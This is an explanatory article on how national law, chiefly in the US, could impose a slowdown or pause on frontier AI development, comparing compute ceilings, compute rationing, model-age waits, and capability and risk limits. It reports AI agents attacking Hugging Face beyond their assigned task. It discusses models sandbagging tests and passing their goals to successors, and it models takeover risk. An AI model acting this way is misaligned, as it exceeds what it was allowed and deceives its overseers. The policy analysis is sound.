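# National regulation of frontier AI development during a slowdown or pause

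## What a slowdown is, and what the law already requires

National regulation of frontier AI development governs how companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. So far it mostly requires them to write down, publish and follow safety practices. A slowdown would add a rule that delays the development of systems above a stated capability. Governments or companies might agree on such a rule among themselves, but each country would still need its own statutes, officials and penalties to enforce it. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States, so American law matters most.

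### Models, compute and research automation

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually define the term by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train the model. The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of its two lead authors. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs, counting the original training run together with any later substantial modification. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 116 days of nonstop work to reach that threshold.

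Training produces *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, so a thief who copies the weights has the model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that nearly all of them require developers to protect the weights.

*Inference* means running the finished model. External inference serves outside customers, but a developer can also run the model for its own staff. Developers increasingly use their models to help design, code and test the next ones, a practice called *AI research automation*. Its end point is full *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which models build their successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, said in November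 2026 that no model can yet do this on its own but that one may be "capable of it in the near future". The same article cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. A law that regulated only the size of training runs would not limit that gain.

### Slowdown, pause and ordinary safety regulation

A slowdown, a pause and ordinary safety regulation differ in what a compliant company may do next. Under ordinary safety regulation, a developer that has assessed its risks and published its framework may start training its next model immediately. Under a slowdown (some sources call it "pacing"), the developer must wait or use fewer resources, even if it has met those requirements. A pause is the extreme case, in which no developer may advance frontier capabilities for a time.

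Some rules fit more than one of these categories. Suppose a law forbids training models above some capability level until the developer's safeguards meet a standard. The law delays nobody if every company already meets the standard, but it is a pause if no company knows how to meet it, even if the statute doesn't call it one. Judging how much such a bill would slow development therefore requires examining the standard itself.

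People disagree about whether slowing down is enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely if they slow down. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, Senator Bernie Sanders responds by comparing AI development to racing towards a cliff, and says the driver should brake. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares it to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a lower speed does not make the driver safe because he cannot see the edge.

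Slowing development leaves time to react only if evaluators can tell how close a model is to a dangerous capability. Otherwise, it just delays the disaster. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, whose essay Common Dreams summarises, think that nobody can yet do this reliably. They conclude that approving models case by case would let companies continue dangerous development with official approval.

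Countries would still need domestic law under an international agreement, because treaties bind states and AI companies would not be parties to one. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty which does not take effect by its own terms becomes enforceable federal law only when Congress implements it. As is usual, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to prohibit in its own penal law what the treaty forbids, and Congress passed an implementing act in 1998. An agreement among companies would be weaker than a treaty because any of them could withdraw, and competitors who jointly hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei conceding that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

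### How the question became practical in 2026

The companies building frontier models had argued about safety for years while speeding up, but in September 2026 some of their leaders called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that risk prevention can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was far outside their assigned task.

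His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit *embedded auditors*, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making models behave as intended. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him the same day.

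President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were less receptive to the calls. Trump dismissed them on 14 September and called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Johnson told the companies to slow themselves down if they wished, but he ruled out a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China", a remark reported in NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Hakeem Jeffries, then House minority leader, wanted Congress to act at once.

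The White House Accord on Super Intelligence emerged that month, signed by Trump, Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes the accord as largely concerned with internal and external auditors who assess safety. It also describes the accord as voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

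Anthropic then slowed some of its own work. On 30 November it disclosed that it had delayed *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models. Anthropic also will not use any model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Smaller research runs continue.

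Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for either the original date or the new one, and that the company had already told investors about the delay in an October filing. The blog acknowledges that the filing also counts in Anthropic's favor, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticizes the length of the wait. It supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

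Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add at most roughly 12 to 18 months, the lower half of the "year or two" he had hoped for in September. The actual delay could be shorter, because a developer could use older models to keep improving its next one while it waited.

The waiting period is one of five principles he proposed for legislation. Three others (risk assessments, outside testing and embedded auditors) are mainly ordinary safety regulation, though he would let the government block a model that failed its tests. The fifth would forbid training or deploying models above a given capability without matching safeguards, so its effect would depend entirely on the standard. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass humans. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)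 observes that their proposal does not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

There is reason to judge the companies by the bills they back. In a post on X, which Common Dreams reproduces, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called Amodei's essay very good. But he said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. One of the lobbyists later promised to revise the draft.

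### The law in December 2026

American states have legislated first, with light requirements close to what the larger companies already did. CSIS found that every framework it compared requires developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the risks of their models and take measures against those risks. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes this requirement.

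The three state acts differ mainly on audits. Illinois requires an outside audit, California only asks developers to disclose whether they used one, and New York dropped its audit requirement before the governor signed the act. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state acts.

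Several federal bills would go further than state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describe the bills that would authorize halting an AI system. None has become law.

| Law or bill | Status | Main content | Can it stop or slow development? |
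|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law; the governor signed it in September 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports | No: disclosure and reports only |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No: disclosure and reports only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Published safety framework, compulsory outside audit | No: disclosure and audits only |
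| EU AI Act | Law since 2024 | Risk assessment and mitigation, security | No general limit on training; under Article 93 the European Commission can demand that a provider restrict or recall a model on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill of July 2026; Trahan is reworking it | Frameworks, audits, incident reports, licensed auditors for the largest developers | Yes, for a limited time, if a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
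| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee since July 2026 | Developers must keep the ability to shut systems down | Yes: the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Yes: it would also pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards exist |

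Only the Sanders–Casar bill would pause all frontier AI development. The other two bills apply to particular systems when something has gone wrong or is about to, so they are poorly suited to holding every developer to a common pace.

### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the federal bills, sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun to, is a *frontier developer*. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and must tell the government about *critical safety incidents*, such as theft of weights or loss of control.

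A *large* frontier developer also has gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending, counted with its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. It must also publish and obey a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit. For a *very large* developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending. It must also retain an *independent verification organisation*, a government-licensed private auditor, to assess it continuously. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them, which matters if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

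Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill with Trahan on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees. Its first six sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed for committee action in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, for new language on containing AI systems. The House left for the election campaign instead. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors.

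The election changed the bargaining. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress takes office in January.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The original would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. This displacement of state law by federal law is called *preemption*. Her outline of 19 November would preempt only the weaker state laws and leave the stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Broadband Breakfast had found no bill text by 26 November. As described, the rewrite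 would give officials more information about research automation without limiting it.

To pass any of this, Democrats need four Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster. Trump remains hostile to anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans may support a bill. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

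## Choosing what the rule limits

Developers turn chips, data and new methods into more capable models, and those models then help with the next round of research. A law could slow this cycle early, by limiting how many chips go into training or research, or late, by forbidding models that are too capable or too dangerous. Officials can count chips but have no such direct measure of danger, so the limits that target the risk most directly also depend most on judgement.

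### A ban on large training runs

The simplest limit is a ceiling on training compute, which bars anyone from training a model with more than a stated number of operations. The *compute threshold* in the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, only determines which companies have duties. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a ban would require governments to gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, check that nobody used them for forbidden training, and restrict research that would weaken the ceiling. Companies could keep running their existing models. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member would still have to impose the ban at home.

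The ban targets training because training a model is easier to detect than running one. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He doubts that a government could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A ban is therefore much weaker if it starts after someone has trained a dangerous model.

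A ceiling on training compute slows progress because more compute has generally produced more capable models. But researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that this *algorithmic progress* cuts the necessary compute by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. These gains compound, so if methods improve threefold a year, then after two years a model trained at the limit matches one that would originally have taken 9 times the permitted compute. At a sixfold yearly gain, the multiple is 36, and at sixtyfold it is 3,600.

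| Yearly gain in efficiency | After two years, a legal run of 10²⁶ operations matches an original run of | Operations that then suffice to match an original run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 × 10²² |

The falling numbers in the last column mean that inspectors' work would get harder. After two years of sixtyfold annual gains, 100 chips could do in just over three days what 10,000 of the same chips would take about 116 days to do at the start.

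Officials could lower the ceiling every year, but they would have to monitor more clusters, including smaller ones. Barnett expects control through compute to fail altogether if a single consumer chip ever becomes enough. The ban might slow the erosion a little, because developers could no longer test new methods at the largest scale, but smaller experiments would remain legal. He concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

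A developer could also evade the ceiling with methods that already exist. It could split one large run among many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring, or improve its models in ways that barely add to the count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, so it performed better when it had more computing power to answer with. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell short of the 10²⁶ operations that would have brought it under SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed that same month.

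Even honest developers would disagree about which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute that generates artificial training data, or the compute wasted when a run fails and has to restart. A model that keeps learning while customers use it has no clear end to its training. If a large model discovers a better design for a small one, should the large model's compute count toward the small one's total? A legislature can answer each of these questions, but the answers would go out of date quickly, and developers would arrange their work to stay just under the limit.

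Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue more broadly in *The LLM Mirage* that compute is a poor indicator of whether a system is dangerous. They point to the small models that Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware, each about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. This is a good argument against using compute to control weapons, but a weaker one against using it in a slowdown, because a small model built to recognise targets won't design its own successor.

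In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that limited exports of advanced chips and model weights, using training compute as its main threshold. Within four months, a new administration had announced that it would rescind the rule, calling it a burden on industry. That December, it allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie attribute these reversals to the lack of an agreed statement of the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Without one, they argue, officials could bargain over the threshold to serve industrial policy. A statute that banned training above a threshold could reduce this danger by stating which capabilities the threshold is meant to prevent. Officials who wanted to raise it would then have to explain how the higher threshold would still prevent those capabilities.

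### Rationing a company's compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes several rules that the United States could adopt by itself. It presents them as tentative, after about a week of work. The best known is a *compute allocation rule*, which limits how a company divides its compute among different uses. In the paper's example, at least 70% must go to external inference and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including training new models.

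This avoids some of the counting problems of a training ban. Artificial data, failed runs and thousands of small experiments would all come out of the same 5%, so nobody would need to decide which of them count as training. The company also keeps most of its revenue because it can still serve customers.

However, limiting research to 5% of a company's chips doesn't fix the number of research chips. If a company with a million chips used to spend half of them on research, the rule would cut its research fleet from 500,000 chips to 50,000. But if the company bought another million chips, its 5% would grow to 100,000, and with 10 million chips in total it would be back to 500,000. Revenue from serving customers would help pay for this growth, and better methods would get more out of each research chip. A legislature could instead cap the number of research chips, or lower the percentage as the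 fleet grows. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits among its alternatives and expects officials to adjust the shares as they measure how fast capabilities are rising.

A company could also cheat by disguising research as customer service. It might ask an outside firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back. The outside firm could also run the attempts in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the graded results. All of this would nominally be external inference. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on anything they save while serving customers. Embedded auditors would check that inference reported as external really was.

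The 25% for safety is harder to police, because much research makes models both safer and more capable, and the company knows far better than any regulator which goal it is pursuing. By default, the company would have to publish all results and code from this research. This is meant to remove the incentive to cheat, because a company that used its safety compute to build better models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors could approve exceptions, for instance for code that reveals how a model is built.

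The drawback is that a company that fears leaks may keep its best models and methods out of its safety research, which makes the research less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5%, which is low enough to tolerate even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and moving towards 25% once the publication rules work. Its forecasts rely on the untested assumption that the full 25% would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of ordinary research compute. For the company with a million chips, that doubles effective research compute from 50,000 chips to 100,000.

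If the share for external inference rises to 100%, the rule becomes a pause. Any chip without a customer has to stand idle, and the company cannot train a frontier model. The AI Futures Project proposes this as a stopgap that a government could impose with almost no preparation. Some progress could still continue, because companies could produce training data in advance and store it until the pause ended, and their human staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. The pause would also halt safety research that needs many chips, unless the government made an exception and policed it.

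### Making researchers use older models

Another proposal from the AI Futures Project would limit AI research automation rather than the number of chips. Developers could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose works the same way but is much shorter.

Having to use nine-month-old models barely slows a developer while models contribute little to research. Once models do most of the work and improve quickly, the newest is far better than one from nine months ago, and the rule slows research much more. A fixed compute ration causes most of its delay early. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the nine-month wait would allow faster progress than rationing at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. It prefers that pattern because extra time is worth more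 when models are more dangerous and can also do more to help with safety.

The wait also means that the public would probably get to use a new model before its developer could use it for research, which reverses the usual order and gives everyone else time to react. It would delay any attempt by the model to sabotage research or to train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that self-improvement will ever take off should find the rule easy to accept, since on their view developers would lose almost nothing by waiting.

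Enforcement would depend on the meaning of "finished training", because developers often update a model after release. If every update made a model count as new, companies would put off minor repairs, but if none did, a company could keep improving a model for a year and still call it old. A company could also improve an old model's results without changing its weights, by giving it better software or more computing time per task. Developers could also avoid the rule through contractors. With the newest models on public sale, an outside firm could do research with one and sell the results to the model's developer, unless the law bound everyone who does AI research.

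Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to fix a program that handles data for both a product and training. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to judge such cases. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

The nine-month wait does not limit larger training runs or the work of human researchers. If most progress still comes from those, the rule on its own would slow development very little.

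### A ceiling on measured capability

Compute and the age of models are stand-ins for capability. A law could limit capability directly by forbidding any model that scores above a set level in tests. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, but giving more weight to dangerous skills and adding some private tests that companies can't prepare for. It would use the scores mainly to tighten or loosen other limits, but it also mentions a direct limit, under which models above a certain score could not assist AI research.

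A ceiling on all models has a timing problem, because developers discover what a model can do by training and testing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, which is also when they are hardest to assess. By the time a company finds that its new model is over the limit, it has already broken the law and the weights exist. To avoid this, the law would have to require developers to test models at intervals during training and to stop some distance below the ceiling. Nobody knows how wide that margin should be.

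Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. The same model can score higher with more computing time per answer or better supporting software, so one that passes in January may exceed the limit in June even if nobody has retrained it. A workable rule would specify the test conditions and require companies to repeat the test when those conditions change.

The most direct way to cheat on a capability ceiling is *sandbagging*, which means training a model to underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. They could train the model further on research tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears, while AI auditors searched the company's research for signs that staff had taught the model to hide it. But if Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, a capability ceiling is the wrong limit to impose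 first, because it depends entirely on those measurements. A compute ration would still slow a company whose tests were poor.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

A very capable model under tight control may be safer than a weaker one with free access to its developer's systems, so the AI Futures Project regards a limit on risk as the ideal. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible catastrophe. They would rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a stated level. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and might require the result to stay under 1% a month.

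A risk limit slows a company only when slowing makes it safer. Suppose staff catch a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor. A compute ration would let the company keep using that model within its 5%, while a risk limit would give it a strong reason to withdraw the model. Under a risk limit, a company could also earn permission to move faster by adopting a safer method, even one that used ten times the compute.

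The 1% comes from an illustration. The AI Futures Project supposes that, at full speed, 18 months would separate AI that fully automates coding from AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task. In this scenario, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%, but regulation could reduce it to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the chance that all three get through a month safely is 0.99³, or about 97%. Over 17 months, it falls to 0.99⁵¹, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of catastrophe.

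But a slowdown is supposed to make the dangerous period longer. If the same three companies stayed at the limit for 30 months, the cumulative risk would reach about 60%. The law therefore has to lower the monthly ceiling as the slowdown lengthens, or add a second ceiling on the total risk.

Even a 1% risk is far above what regulators accept elsewhere. The AI Futures Project compares it with the US aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is roughly 14,000 times as high, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. Yet the project doubts that companies could easily meet this limit while AI was improving so quickly.

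No assessor can show that a risk estimate of 1% is better than one of 3%. Airlines make millions of flights, so investigators can compare predictions with crashes, but nobody can do that for an event that happens once and can't be undone. The event is also hard to define usefully. "A billion people are dead" is clear but comes too late, and an earlier event such as "the chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data center" is harder to define precisely. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing report on risk at frontier developers gives no numerical estimate, so assessors would need, from the start, a skill that nobody has yet demonstrated.

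Companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could press for high ones. The authors concede that nobody could prove an assessor's judgement was biased. A 70% inference rule is hard to misuse against one disliked company because every company must meet the same percentage. A company might bribe officials to overlook a violation, but records of chip use would contradict the official account. A monthly limit also rewards companies for being safe next month, which may not encourage them to fund research that takes years.

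### A ban on superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill limits development by banning superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors had raised this threshold by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" humans "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, whatever else it can do.

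The revised definition still doesn't explain how to divide human ability into domains, or whether a system must beat an average person or the best expert. A company could exploit these gaps by building a model that far surpassed humans at AI research but was poor at other things.

Two further provisions of the bill would stop such a company. The first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), would pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before advanced systems were deployed. The second would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive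 humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) attacks this part of the bill. The libertarian magazine reports that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill names six, starting with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The sponsors say in their press release that existing models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their account the bill would outlaw models that people use today. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

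Vagueness and breadth are separate faults here. A ban on models that can deceive humans is fairly clear but very broad, because many current models can do so. Someone who wants an immediate pause may see that breadth as the purpose of the bill. "Could lead to superintelligence" is vague, because applying it requires a prediction about technology that doesn't exist. That vagueness matters because the bill would impose criminal penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for some violations. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges estimate how much risk an imagined, typical version of a crime involves. The Court did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. By that reasoning, the six named traits, which officials can test for in an actual system, are more likely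 to survive a court challenge than the general phrase.

The phrase would also give officials a great deal of power, because almost any advance in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence. A department with that mandate could find grounds to act against nearly any developer. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants stronger controls, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

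In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar describes recursive self-improvement as a target of the bill, although Reason found the term only once in the text, without a definition. In November he proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. It would still have to specify how much AI help developers may use. Developers have used software to write software for decades, and according to Reason, METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the use of AI in research. Casar would probably need a numerical limit, such as one on the age or test score of the models researchers may use, which would make his bill resemble the nine-month rule.

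### Covering models or companies

A statute also needs a *trigger*, the test that decides who has to obey it. SB 1047 used a property of the model, its training compute, with a minimum training cost of $100 million added later. In a paper written before Ball joined the White House science office, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed using a property of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or on compute. American law already regulates banks and insurers by company, because their risky products change too fast for a law that lists them.

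A company that trained ten different models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each would never cross a model threshold of 10²⁶, although it would have used nine times that amount in total. A trigger based on company spending would cover it. Such a trigger would also have covered the developer of o1-mini, whatever the size of that model. The law could then address risks not tied to a particular model, such as the theft of a new training method or sabotage by an employee. It would apply to only five to ten American firms and would exempt start-ups and university laboratories from the paperwork. If states wrote the rules, a company trigger would also reduce the risk that they counted training compute differently, making the same model legal in Oregon and illegal in Nevada.

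A company trigger can miss a small firm with a good method. After two years of sixtyfold progress, the group with 100 chips could train a model that once required a frontier developer, and no plausible spending threshold would cover it. Large companies might also move risky research into separate firms, which is why the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

In a slowdown, the choice of trigger depends partly on the kind of limit. A compute ration and a monthly risk ceiling both need a company trigger, because the ration divides up a company's whole fleet and the ceiling covers everything a company does. A training ban can apply to anyone with enough chips. The FRONTIER Act already combines the two triggers, using training compute for its basic duties and money for the heavier ones. A slowdown statute could also combine them by rationing compute for the largest developers and banning everyone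 else from training runs above a ceiling, which officials would lower as methods improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for such mixtures and take no position on how strict the duties should be.

### How the limits compare

These ratings assume that auditors have access to the companies' internal information. "Political abuse" covers a government punishing a company it dislikes or relaxing a limit for its friends.

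| Limit | Ease of checking | Room for political abuse | Fit to the actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a compute threshold | Fairly easy while frontier training needs huge clusters; harder each year | Low against a single company, but lobbying can move the threshold | Weak, and weaker as methods improve |
| 70% external inference, 25% published safety research, 5% other uses | Moderate: auditors must confirm that the customers are genuine | Low: the same shares apply to everyone | Moderate: most of the delay comes early, and research grows with the fleet |
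| 100% external inference | Easier: any frontier training breaks the rule | Low | Blunt: it stops most safety research too |
| No AI research with models under nine months old | Moderate to hard: auditors must decide what counts as AI research | Moderate: officials could classify the same work differently | Good for self-improvement; no limit on larger training runs |
| Ceiling on measured capability | Hard: companies can hide abilities, and scores vary with the test | Moderate: much depends on who picks the tests | Good if the tests work, though it ignores safeguards |
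| Ceiling on assessed risk, such as 1% a month | Hardest: nobody can check the estimates against events | High | Best in principle, if the assessors are competent and independent |
| Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Hard for the general terms, easier for some named traits | High while "could lead to" remains undefined | Aimed at the worst outcome, but it also covers models already in use |

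## Powers that exist without a new statute

Until Congress acts, a slowdown in the United States could come only from the President's existing powers, state law or an agreement among the companies. The President can cut off foreign access to chips and models within hours, but he has no clear power to stop an American company from training a model at home. A state can regulate training within its borders, but developers can train elsewhere. An agreement could cover every company that signed it, but it might well be illegal.

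### The President's economic powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry in the interest of "national defense", a term that Congress has since widened to cover many civilian emergencies. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks it first among the laws that officials could use to oversee AI without new legislation. The government can use the act's priorities power to make a company fill certain contracts before all others, and its allocations power to distribute materials, services and facilities. The Commerce Department could therefore try to allocate AI chips only to companies that accept a limit on training, or order the other companies to put different work first.

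That would come close to a compute allocation rule without a new statute, but it would be unprecedented. No administration has used the allocations power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the priorities power to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict any industry. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the act exists to secure supplies and is a poor basis for restricting models. They accept that advanced chips might count as a scarce material, which the act forbids people to hoard, but a developer that runs its chips day and night is not really hoarding them. Weights are not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them.

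The act's power to collect information has a firmer basis. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, to require developers to report on large training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. Critics objected that the act concerns production, not restriction. LawAI considers that objection dubious when applied to a reporting duty, but notes that earlier surveys under the act covered an industry at a single point in time, while this duty had no end date. Nobody had challenged the order in court by the time President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Congress last renewed the act in 2019, for six years, so using these powers now depends on a later extension.

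The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national, once he has declared an emergency that arises largely outside the United States. Biden's Commerce Department relied on it to propose requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who might be training powerful models. A President could go further and forbid those customers to rent chips, or make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. The act exempts "informational materials", which may or may not include model weights. It does not clearly cover an American company that trains a model in Texas on its own chips.

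Export controls are the third power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a *deemed export*). To act immediately, the bureau sends a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without public rulemaking. Nvidia received one in August 2022 that covered sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

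Export controls could also cover unpublished weights, which would stop a developer's foreign employees from working with them. This is probably the closest export law comes to slowing domestic training. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warns that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government. The controls generally no longer apply once a developer has published its weights for anyone to download.

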